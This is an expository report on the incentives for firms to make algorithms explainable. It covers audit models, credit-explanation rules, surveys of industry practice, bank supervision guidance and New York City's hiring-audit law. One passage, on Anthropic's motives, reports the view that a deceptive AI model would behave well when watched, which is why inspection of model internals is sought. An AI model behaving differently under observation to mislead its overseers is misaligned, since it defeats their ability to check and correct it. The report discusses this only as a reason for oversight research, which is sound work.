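In the 2022 model, an algorithm may do something harmful that its owner never intended, which Lambin and Raizonville call misconduct. The firm can look for misconduct and correct it before launch, and a regulator may audit the algorithm too. Harm follows only if both miss the problem. The firm chooses x and p to minimise

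C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

The table explains the symbols and gives invented values for an example, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Explainability, from 0 to 1 | The firm chooses it |
| p | Compliance, the chance that there is no misconduct | 0.8 |
| C(x) | Cost of moving x away from its unregulated level | 50(x − 0.2)² |
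| Ψ(x, p) | Cost to the firm of checking and correcting its algorithm | Falls by 30 per unit of x |
| m | Chance that the regulator audits the firm | 0.5 |
| η(x) | Audit efficacy, the chance that an audit finds misconduct that is there | Rises by 0.4 per unit of x |
| F | Fine for proven misconduct | 500 |

The harm from misconduct, K, is 1,000 in the example. It falls on other people, so the firm's costs don't include it. The regulator chooses m to minimise the cost of auditing plus the expected harm from misconduct that both checks miss.

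Explainability affects the firm's costs in opposite ways. It makes self-checking cheaper, but it may also help the regulator catch the firm. The firm raises x until a further small increase would cost as much as it saved:

C′(x) = saving on self-checking − (1 − p) × m × η′(x) × F

Here C′(x) is the marginal cost of explainability, which is 100(x − 0.2) in the example, and η′(x) is the marginal gain in audit efficacy. If p and m stay fixed, the right-hand side is 30 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 500 = 10, so the firm picks x = 0.30, slightly above the 0.20 it would choose without regulation.

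For society, the condition is

C′(x) = saving on self-checking + (1 − p) × m × η′(x) × K

The fine drops out because it only moves money from the firm to the government, but better audits now count as a benefit because they prevent real harm. The right-hand side is 30 + 40 = 70, and society would pick x = 0.90. Raising x from 0.30 to 0.90 would leave the firm $18,000 worse off and society as a whole, including the firm, $18,000 better off.

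Lambin and Raizonville prove that firms choose too little explainability when explainability helps auditors and compliance is no higher than it should be. In the example, if explainability didn't help auditors, the firm's choice and the best level for society would both be 0.50.

### When firms make their systems harder to understand

Suppose explainability helps the auditors twice as much, so that η′ is 0.8. The firm's right-hand side is now 30 − 40, or −10, and it picks x = 0.10. This is obfuscation, which means making a system less explainable than it would be without regulation. For example, the firm might choose a more complicated model than it needs, or keep poor records of how it built it. Society would want the system to be as explainable as possible.

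The general result is that a firm invests in explainability only if doing so makes self-checking much cheaper without making audits much more effective. In the example, the firm switches from investing to obfuscating when η′ passes 0.6.

The size of the fine has a less obvious effect. With p fixed, doubling the fine in the original example would push the firm from 0.30 down to 0.10. But a bigger fine also makes the firm comply more, which leaves it with less to hide. Lambin and Raizonville work through a case in which p and m adjust, and there the firm invests if

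η³ × K × F > 4η′

In the paper's illustration, where K is 1 and F is 4, the firm invests in explainability when η³ is greater than η′. If audits already find 90% of misconduct in the ordinary version of the algorithm, the firm makes it more explainable as long as η′ is below about 0.73. If audits find half of it, the firm obfuscates once η′ passes 0.125. Doubling the fine doubles both limits. In this example, weak audits and small fines therefore cause obfuscation, and an effective regulator has much less to worry about.

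They also consider a firm and a regulator that understand the algorithm equally well. Their general condition then implies that the firm invests only if its chance of complying is above one half, so the incentive to hide is strongest where misconduct is most likely. (The working paper gives two-thirds instead of one half, apparently because of an algebra error.)

If the regulator can't detect any misconduct in the ordinary version, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. The regulator has no reason to audit, so the firm has no fine to fear. Lambin and Raizonville think this explains why most machine-learning algorithms are black boxes. That seems too strong, because regulators can find some faults without understanding an algorithm, as researchers did with the health-care algorithm.

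Lambin and Raizonville suggest that if audits would lead firms to obfuscate, the government might do better not to audit, or to set a minimum explainability standard. The case for giving up audits is weak even in their model. An unaudited firm has no reason to spend money on compliance, so misconduct is certain and the expected harm in the example is the full $1 million. With p at 0.8, the expected harm is at most $200,000, even if every audit misses the misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville expect compliance to be very low when firms obfuscate, but it can't be lower than without audits. Audits can therefore reduce harm even if they make the algorithm harder to understand. They would be a mistake only if they and the firm's response to them cost more than the harm they prevented.

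A minimum standard is more promising. If the law required x to be at least 0.90, the firm would have to provide what society wants, regardless of how much that helped the auditors. But someone would have to define and measure explainability. Lambin and Raizonville suggest tests that identify which inputs cause an algorithm's decisions, or a technical analysis of its code, which they admit would be very demanding.

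### Announcing how explainable a system is

These results assume that the regulator doesn't know how explainable an algorithm is when it decides whether to audit. If firms have to disclose this, the regulator may leave explainable systems alone because their owners have probably checked them well, or it may audit them more because it expects to find more there. Lambin and Raizonville call the second response regulatory opportunism.

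Suppose audits in the example find about half of all misconduct. If each extra 0.1 of declared explainability lowers the chance of an audit by two percentage points, the firm raises x from 0.30 to about 0.40. If each extra 0.1 instead raises the chance by two points, x falls to about 0.20 and the firm invests nothing.

When explainability does not affect how well audits work, disclosure always increases explainability and compliance. Disclosure backfires when fines are small and explainability helps auditors a lot but barely reduces the firm's own costs. Lambin and Raizonville propose changing the regulator's legal objective so that it has no reason to pursue easy cases. Auditing firms at random, or according to how much harm they could do, would have a similar effect. They also note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

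Another solution is to audit in ways that don't depend on explainability. A regulator could submit pairs of claims to the insurer that differ only in whether the receipt is printed or handwritten, and compare the decisions. The insurer couldn't avoid this test by making its model harder to explain, so it would lose nothing by understanding the model better. However, the regulator would need to suspect that the type of receipt affects decisions before it could design the test.

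### Explanations aimed at a known concern

A regulator may also have to decide whether to allow complex models. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) study a lender that wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible and a regulator that also wants similar scores for minority and other applicants. The regulator can insist on a model simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex model and check a short description of it.

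The description is a linear regression that summarises the model's predictions using a few of its inputs. The regulator decides what the weights in this summary must be, and the lender can use any model that produces them. Blattner and colleagues show that when the two sides want different predictions for the same borrowers, the regulator should allow complex models if

error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

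where "the disagreement" is the difference between the lender's preferred predictions and the regulator's. If they disagree about only a few inputs, for example, a short summary can cover nearly all of the disagreement, and forcing the lender to use a simple model would sacrifice accuracy for little benefit.

They tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. They used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and assumed that the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. Without an explanation, the lender's complex model approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points with a general explanation, based on the five variables that best predict repayment, and to almost zero with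 a targeted explanation, based on the five that best predict minority status.

The general explanation included the share of a person's credit accounts that had ever been overdue. The regulator's limits cut the weight on this variable from 0.256 to 0.143. As a result, a share ten percentage points higher raised the predicted chance of default by 1.1 points less than it did without the limits.

A 2023 draft by Blattner and colleagues gives fuller results:

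| Lender's model | Gap in approvals (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation beats the simple model on every measure, so both the lender and the regulator should prefer it. But the near-zero gap in approvals depends partly on the 85% cutoff. Average predicted repayment was 4.0 points higher for majority applicants, so a lender with a different cutoff might still approve them at a higher rate. The targeted explanation also increased prediction error, by more than half as much as switching to the simple model did.

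The study also used a weak simple model, a linear regression on five variables. A richer but still readable model, like the later one for pneumonia, might have done much better on the credit data. The study is therefore good evidence against requiring very simple models, but not against requiring readable models in general.

The bigger limitation for undetected harm is that the regulator already knows what it is worried about. Even with the general explanation, it set the weights to narrow a gap it had identified. If the regulator knows who belongs to which group, the best explanation is a comparison of the two groups' average predictions, which is a form of output testing. A check designed around race would miss, for example, a fault that affects people with handwritten receipts.

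Blattner and colleagues accept that regulators could check real outcomes instead, but point out that these often arrive late and that a bad result may just be bad luck. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish regulatory checks made before training, between training and launch, and after launch. Explanations are probably most useful between training and launch, when the model exists but nobody can yet observe its effects on people.

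### Explanations for customers

Many proposed rules would require firms to explain decisions to the people affected. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that a duty to explain everything can leave both firms and customers worse off.

An earlier version by Mohammadi and colleagues sets out a model of two competing firms, such as lenders. Leaving out a fixed amount that is the same whichever firm the customer chooses, a customer's benefit from one of them is

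θ × quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × d

where θ is how much the customer cares about quality and ξ is how fully the firm explains its decisions, from 0 to 1. The distance d is large if the firm's explanations don't suit this customer's case, and t is the cost of a poor fit.

When both firms explain everything, ξ is 1 and the last term disappears, so explanations give customers no reason to prefer either firm. The firms then have to differ in some other way or fight a price war. In the version where customers choose mainly by quality, one firm cuts its quality to the minimum, charges half as much as its rival and serves a third of the customers. Full explanation can hurt people in this way. Partial or optional explanations can let the firms stay different without cutting quality.

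The earlier version found that an unregulated market could do as well as a regulated one, but the published article finds that flexible rules do better than either full explanation or no regulation. Carnegie Mellon University quotes one of the researchers, Tim Derdenger, warning against using the same rule in every market.

We can learn little from this research about finding faults, because the products in the model have no hidden faults and customers value explanations for their own sake. The earlier version also assumes that explanations cost the firm nothing and don't reduce accuracy. If explanations exposed a fault that was harming customers, that would be a further benefit, which the model leaves out. A firm could also study its own AI system thoroughly without telling customers anything, and in this model that wouldn't affect how it competed.

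Firms may ignore a duty to explain if the fines are too small. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates what a shop would lose if its whole rule for sending out discounts had to fit in one sentence. It uses data from an experiment in which an electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. A black-box neural network that chose whom to target would have earned $3.03 per customer. The best rule with three conditions would have earned $2.80, which is 23 cents, or about 7.5%, less.

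For a firm with 10 million customers, that is $2.3 million a month. A $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million, so a firm that cared only about money might keep the black box. It would switch if the chance of enforcement were above 11.5%. This compares one month's loss with one fine, so a firm that expected to lose the money every month would switch only if the expected fine were larger.

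Whether opaque models hurt customers may depend on how competitive the market is. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that competing firms often use accurate black-box models to offer better deals, while a monopolist can use the same model to extract as much as possible from each customer. He adds that simple rules sometimes discriminate more than complex ones. Competition could also reduce the harm from a hidden fault, even if nobody finds it. If one lender's model rejects good borrowers, a rival with a different model may approve them. That protection disappears if both lenders buy the same model or train on similar records.

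### Lower liability for more explainable systems

Courts could also reward explainability directly. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a conference presentation, proposes that developers owe less for harm when their systems are more explainable. The proposal covers risks that the presentation treats as unavoidable, such as chatbots making things up. Courts would use industry benchmarks of explainability to help decide whether a harm was unavoidable or came from poor design. A poster from the same project, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks* (2025), describes the same scheme.

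The idea resembles a negligence rule, except that liability falls gradually. It would give a developer a reason to invest even in methods that don't reduce the cost of its own checks. It might also partly offset the fear that an explainable system will give victims' lawyers better evidence.

The reward is weak, however, when harm is likely to go undetected. Suppose a system does $10 million of harm, and each improvement of 0.1 on the benchmark cuts the developer's share of the damages by five percentage points. A 0.1 improvement is worth $500,000 to the developer if it is certain to have to pay, but only $25,000 if the chance of having to pay is 5%.

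The discount could also discourage other kinds of care. A developer that had earned a 50% reduction would save only $3 million by preventing $6 million of harm, so it would not spend $4 million on a precaution that prevented it, even though society should want it to. Victims would also receive less because the developer had scored well on a test, even if nobody had used the explanations to look for faults. Letting the industry set the benchmarks makes this more likely, since developers would probably prefer tests they can pass cheaply.

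A safer version would reduce liability only for developers that can show they searched for the kind of fault that caused the harm. This would be closer to ordinary negligence and would reward developers for searching.

### How realistic the assumptions are

All of these models treat explainability as measurable, but they measure it differently. Lambin and Raizonville represent it as a single number, which nobody has yet worked out how to calculate. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest counting how many inputs an explanation covers, such as six out of eight. Zhang uses the simplicity of the AI model. These measures can rate the same system differently. A complex credit model with a SHAP value for every input would get the highest possible score on a count of inputs and a very low score on simplicity.

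A high score on either measure might be a poor guide to the chance of finding a fault. An explanation of the health-care algorithm could have covered every input without revealing that predicting cost was a mistake. A legal standard would need to test whether people find more faults with the explanation than without it, as experiments with planted faults do.

A single number also does not distinguish what a firm understands from what a regulator understands. The developer of a language model can study activations that outside auditors never see. Its research makes self-checking cheaper without making audits more effective, so in the example it would pick 0.50 rather than 0.30. Obfuscation would no longer be a concern, but the auditors would learn nothing from the firm's investment. If regulators or courts could demand the results, the firm would again have a reason to avoid producing them.

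Lambin and Raizonville also assume that explainability usually costs accuracy. The evidence suggests that this cost is often small. In Zhang's experiment, rules with more than three conditions earned about as much as the neural network, with no statistically significant difference. The three-condition rule even earned slightly more than two other black-box methods, though those differences could easily be chance. It was important to build the rule directly from the data, because a rule that summarised the neural network earned only $2.59 per customer. (The summary had less data to learn from at each step, which may explain some of the difference.)

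A lower cost wouldn't necessarily lead to more explainability. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, C(x) affects how far a firm moves from its unregulated level but not in which direction. If the cost in the example were halved, the firm that chose 0.30 would choose 0.40, but the firm that chose 0.10 because explainability helped its auditors so much would choose zero. Cheaper explanation methods will therefore help only if firms want to be more explainable.

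The most doubtful assumption is that explainability makes faults much cheaper to find. In experiments, heat maps were least reliable for shortcuts that nobody suspected. If explainability saved the firm 10 per unit instead of 30 but helped auditors as much as before, the firm would choose 0.10 and obfuscate rather than invest.

That combination seems unlikely, though, because a method that does little to help the firm's engineers would probably do little to help a regulator. If both effects were a third of their original size, the firm would choose an explainability level of about 0.23, and the best level for society would be about 0.43. The firm would have less reason to hide, but society would also gain less from a minimum standard. None of these papers measures either effect at a real firm, and in Lambin and Raizonville's model, whether audits increase or reduce explainability depends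 on the relative size of the two effects.

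## What firms say they do and what they spend

Economic models can show when a firm would gain from understanding its own systems, but not how many firms act on this. Interviews, surveys and budgets give some idea, though most of this evidence is self-reported.

### Who uses the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around thirty of these people described how their organisations used explanation methods. The others were data scientists on teams that didn't use these methods yet.

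Engineers were the main users of explanations, mostly to check models before launch. Engineers read the explanations in five of eight uses that the paper lists, staff such as loan officers and content moderators read them in three, and the people affected by the decisions read them in none. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with the game-theory rule behind SHAP.

Bhatt and colleagues see this as a gap between practice and the ideal of transparency. It is fairly good news for detecting hidden harm, because the experiments with people suggest that engineers who search a model will find more than workers or customers who see one explanation at a time. But these engineers didn't search very widely. They explained single predictions, and none of the people interviewed reported using a method that explains a whole model in a working system. A shortcut that affected only a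 few customers would therefore show up only if somebody happened to explain one of those customers' cases.

Many organisations also judged an explanation by how well it matched an expert's intuition. This helps to weed out unfaithful explanations, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model will also conflict with that intuition. A team that assumes the explanation is wrong could then discard evidence of the fault.

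The data scientists who had no explanation tools mostly wanted help with models that performed badly, a problem their firm already knew about and was probably losing money on. Some in finance needed explanations for internal audits that regulators require, and one company needed them to answer customers' complaints.

The sample probably overstates how much ordinary firms do. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit bodies. Even in this group, one researcher said that "higher-ups" had marketed explainability to staff, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it was sometimes treated as a checkbox exercise.

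The work has become more organised since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems. In studies from before 2022, staff usually improvised their explanations without guidance or support. Many studies since 2023 describe explicit goals, assigned staff and internal audits. In Germany, for example, practitioners said their formal requirements came from regulation, client and business demands, risk management and internal ethics policies. Some of these requirements came from outside the firms, so the trend doesn't show that firms would have done this unprompted.

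The review also covers fairness testing, which is closer to a direct search for harm. In an earlier study it cites, some practitioners had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful bias. A firm with that policy will do nothing about undetected harm, because harm nobody has noticed doesn't cause a public calamity. More recent studies describe routine fairness tests at some firms.

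None of this shows how many faults the work finds. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues also report repeated findings that practitioners misinterpret or distrust the analyses they get.

The apparent progress is hard to measure too, because most studies covered different people at different times. Vaast, whose work the review describes, did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But people who agree to an interview are seldom typical. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that of 94 experts contacted, 14 were interested in taking part. The other 80 may well have been less favourable towards explainability.

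### The gap between concern and action

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute, has recent figures on how many firms worry about explainability and how many do something about it. They come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), it covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and the people who answered were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in it. Some of the results were:

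| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

A year earlier, 40% considered explainability a relevant risk and 26% were mitigating it. Both figures have since fallen, and the gap between them has barely changed.

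Assuming every firm that acts on a risk also considers it relevant, 96% of the firms that consider inaccuracy relevant act on it, compared with 64% for explainability. This gap is roughly what we would expect from firms' financial incentives, because inaccurate outputs and security breaches often cost the firm money directly, while much of the harm from a model that nobody understands may fall on other people.

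Firms that don't mitigate poor explainability may have good reasons, though. Poor explainability makes harm harder to find but isn't a harm in itself. One firm might control inaccuracy by testing outputs and sensibly decide that it doesn't need explanations as well. Another might use a short scorecard that anyone can read, and so have nothing to mitigate. On the other hand, a firm that says it is mitigating the risk may only have installed some free software.

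Earlier McKinsey surveys also found a gap. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* reports that in 2024, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of generative AI and 17% were working on it. In a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 people, respondents named explainability as a source of bad consequences more often than anything except inaccuracy, yet it wasn't among the risks they most often mitigated (McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2025*). The surveys behind the 17% and 23% figures asked different people about different things, so the rise isn't evidence of progress.

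Survey results on AI harm can vary greatly with the wording of the question. In the mid-2025 survey, 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence. In the survey about six months later, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, and 87% said they hadn't had one. The bigger problem, however the question is worded, is that firms can't report harm they haven't noticed, and some of the 87% may not have looked for it.

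### Counting published research

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) counted what firms publish instead of asking them about their work. They treated any firm with at least one AI patent as an AI firm, and collected 679,919 peer-reviewed papers that these firms published between 2010 and 2022. They then used a machine-learning classifier and a separate keyword search to pick out papers on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social effects of AI.

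According to one study, nearly 90% of AI firms do no research on responsible AI. Even among firms with at least one AI publication, only 11.2% did substantive work on it, by the study's definition.

The 90% figure is weak evidence about how much firms invest in explainability. A bank that spends months examining its own credit model has no reason to publish a paper about it. A washing-machine maker with one AI patent counts as an AI firm, even if its products are unlikely to cause undetected harm. Firms can also use SHAP or LIME without doing any research, because the software is free. The figure is better evidence for the narrower claim that few firms help develop new methods, which is what we should expect if rivals can copy the results.

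Ahmed and colleagues also examined more than 32 million patent citations and found that firms' patents rarely build on responsible AI research. This too is weak evidence about firms' ordinary checks, because finding a fault in a model seldom leads to a patent.

Firms that do publish may not be studying the uses where hidden harm matters most. In a sample of research on generative AI, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 4% of corporate papers covered high-risk areas of use, compared with 6% of academic papers. Only six corporate papers dealt with behavioural topics, and none covered addiction to chatbots. But developers may keep their most relevant findings private, especially those about their own customers.

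Academic and corporate interest in AI explainability is growing. Stanford HAI counted 405 papers on transparency and explainability at six leading AI conferences in 2025, 14% more than in 2024.

### Money and staff

In the survey in the AI Index, most organisations with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million on putting responsible AI into practice. Among those with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million, and 22% expected to spend at least $50 million.

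For a company of that size, $25 million is at most about 0.08% of revenue. The budgets also cover hiring specialists, buying or building technical systems and paying lawyers. The survey doesn't separate out explainability, so a company could spend $50 million on responsible AI without examining how its models work.

Asked what was holding them back, 59% of survey respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, 48% a lack of money or other resources, and 38% technical limitations. Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives, which is a little hard to believe alongside the 48%, since executives usually decide the budget. The shortage of skills is probably real, and Rudin described the same shortage for readable models in 2018.

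For the large AI developers, the most concrete figure is still the computing Google DeepMind used for its first suite of sparse autoencoders, about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. That was a single project on one family of mid-sized models, so we can't infer from it what share of its budget the company spends on internal inspection. The suite is also free for outsiders to use, so the work was partly for the benefit of other researchers.

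In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability, the field's usual name for internal inspection. He also said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and that several other large developers had interpretability teams, but he gave no sums or team sizes.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but it never delivered that share. Explainability was only one of the many kinds of research the computing would have supported.

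Outsiders may find it harder to check such promises in future. The AI Index reports a yearly score for how much large developers disclose, including about their training data and computing. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI says the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability doesn't exist.

Even exact spending totals wouldn't be enough to judge whether firms spend too little on explainability, because that depends on which faults it finds that cheaper checks would miss. A hospital with one readable scorecard might need to spend almost nothing, while a bank with hundreds of complex models could spend millions and still miss a serious fault.

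### Why firms say they pay

Judging by Amodei's essay, Anthropic has several motives for working on interpretability, most prominently safety. Amodei thinks developers can't rule out deception by watching what a model does, since a deceptive model would try to behave well when watched. He sets a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also hopes interpretability will reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has and help block the tricks people use to extract it.

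Another motive is reliability, which helps firms sell AI. Some customers won't use AI for important financial or safety-critical work because nobody can put limits on its mistakes. Amodei says the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which prevents lenders from using opaque models. Anthropic therefore plans to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. Firms also have a scientific motive, because models can predict the structure of proteins and DNA from patterns that people don't yet understand.

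Other companies are most likely to share the sales motive, since they can want more customers without caring about safety. But that motive gives them a reason to supply explanations rather than to find faults. The safety motive gives a company a much stronger reason to look for hidden faults, but it depends on whether the people who run the company care about safety.

Amodei doesn't seem to expect the market alone to produce enough interpretability work. In his essay, he urges rivals to put more resources into it and asks governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. He opposes mandating the inspections for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require. Some of what he argues for also suits Anthropic, which was recruiting for its interpretability team and would benefit if the export controls he supports slowed its Chinese competitors.

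McKinsey's *Building AI trust* makes a more conventional business case, listing five returns on explainability: fewer operational failures, regulatory compliance, better models, more confidence among the people involved, and more users. Finding hidden faults would help with the first three, but a reassuring explanation can increase confidence and attract users even if the model is faulty. McKinsey doesn't quantify any of these returns, and it sells advice to companies that are deciding whether to invest.

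McKinsey reports that organisations that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI are far more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI, and concludes that this spending is "not a tax on innovation". That may be true, but the figures can't establish it, because organisations that make a lot of money from AI can afford bigger budgets and have more systems to look after. Similarly, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 6% of respondents with the largest reported gains from AI also say they work on more of its risks. In the 2025 survey, the equivalent group also reported more bad consequences, so some of them may have started managing risks because something had already gone wrong.

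Asked in the AI Index survey what their responsible AI policies had achieved, 36% of organisations reported better business operations, 30% more customer trust, and only 25% fewer incidents. These answers are opinions, but they suggest that many firms value such policies for reasons other than preventing harm.

Anthropic's spending doesn't give most other firms a reason to do the same. Anthropic can inspect its own models, sell the results to banks and use them to recruit researchers. A small insurer that rents a closed model can't see the model's activations, and its customers are unlikely to choose a policy because the claims software has been studied. The insurer could still examine its own simpler models, but it would have to pay for that out of whatever it saved by finding faults.

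The surveys also don't show what firms would do without outside pressure. In the AI Index survey, 60% of organisations said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and only 12% said no regulation or standard had. Some of the spending that looks voluntary is probably meant to comply with the law or prepare for stricter rules.

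## What happened when firms came under outside pressure

Regulators, courts, insurers and researchers have pressed firms to examine their automated systems. They mostly ask for documents, statistics or reasons, and very rarely require anyone to search for hidden faults. Researchers have measured the effects of this pressure in only a few cases.

### Bank supervision

From 2011 until April 2026, SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on how banks should control their models. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. O'Shaughnessy divides its 21 pages into three parts. Developers were to test a model's accuracy and record its data sources, assumptions and design choices. Validators were to check that the model made sense and keep monitoring it. Managers were to arrange "effective challenge", the independent criticism described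 earlier.

This is a sensible way to find hidden faults, because it makes asking how a model works part of someone's job. It also called for banks to use a variety of tests, since one is rarely enough. But nobody has published a count of the faults that banks found because of it, and outsiders can't easily make one because supervisors keep their examinations of banks confidential.

The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and independent checks, but the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so it applies to a bank's statistical credit model but not to a chatbot that advises borrowers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change,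 adds that banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance.

SR 11-7 wasn't binding either, so the legal change is smaller than it sounds. But the threat of criticism probably persuaded reluctant banks to pay for independent validators. The change matters most for faults that hurt only customers, because banks have little other reason to look for them. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI, so the rules may change again.

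### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, the lender must name every principal factor it actually used. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that telling applicants their score was too low isn't enough.

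The official notes on Regulation B describe one acceptable method, which is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment when the average is 35, 20 points for recent credit applications when the average is 30, and 40 points for income when the average is 45. The gaps are 25, 10 and 5 points, so the lender would list length of employment first.

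Congress wanted the rule to discourage discrimination as well as to inform applicants. An officer of one lender thinks it does discourage discrimination, because developers choosing a variable have to ask whether they are comfortable telling the world that they rely on it. O'Shaughnessy reports that the rule has strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms. It may lead them to prefer readable models for important decisions, and it has created a market for software designed to comply with it. If that is right, the rule is the clearest case of a law getting firms to invest in explainability, although nobody seems to have measured how many lenders chose a different model because of it.

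The rule could also expose some shortcuts. If it applied to the insurer in the earlier examples, "handwritten receipt" would appear in hundreds of refusal letters, where a customer, a journalist or the insurer's own staff might question it. But a lender doesn't have to say how a factor affected the decision, and a reason can look sensible even when the model gives it far too much weight. For example, "length of employment" probably wouldn't raise suspicion, even if the model treated a year of parental leave as unemployment.

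The duty remains in force, but regulators have changed their minds about what satisfies it. During President Trump's first term, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, stressed that the rule was flexible and could be compatible with AI. In 2022, under President Biden, the bureau said that having a model too complicated to understand didn't excuse a lender from the duty. It also warned that explanations based on an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough, which is a problem for methods such as LIME. Such changes make it risky for a lender to pay for a better explanation than the current regulator demands.

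### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. They must pay an independent auditor to examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it.

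The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. It doesn't have to explain how the tool works. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

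In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and online profiles. Across 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two firms can use the same software and only one need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.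 Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed two low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool.

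Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The largest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of a fine were 2%, staying silent would cost an average of about $11,000 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. The models of liability include the same incentive to avoid creating evidence, and at least some firms here seem to have acted on it.

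### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every public audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That doesn't contradict the earlier study, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

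The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 100 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of those known to belong to another. The ratio is 1.0, which looks fair. But if another 100 applicants of unknown group all belonged to the first group and were rejected, that group's selection rate would be 100 out of 300 and the ratio only 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants of unknown group were distributed among the groups in the same way as the known ones.

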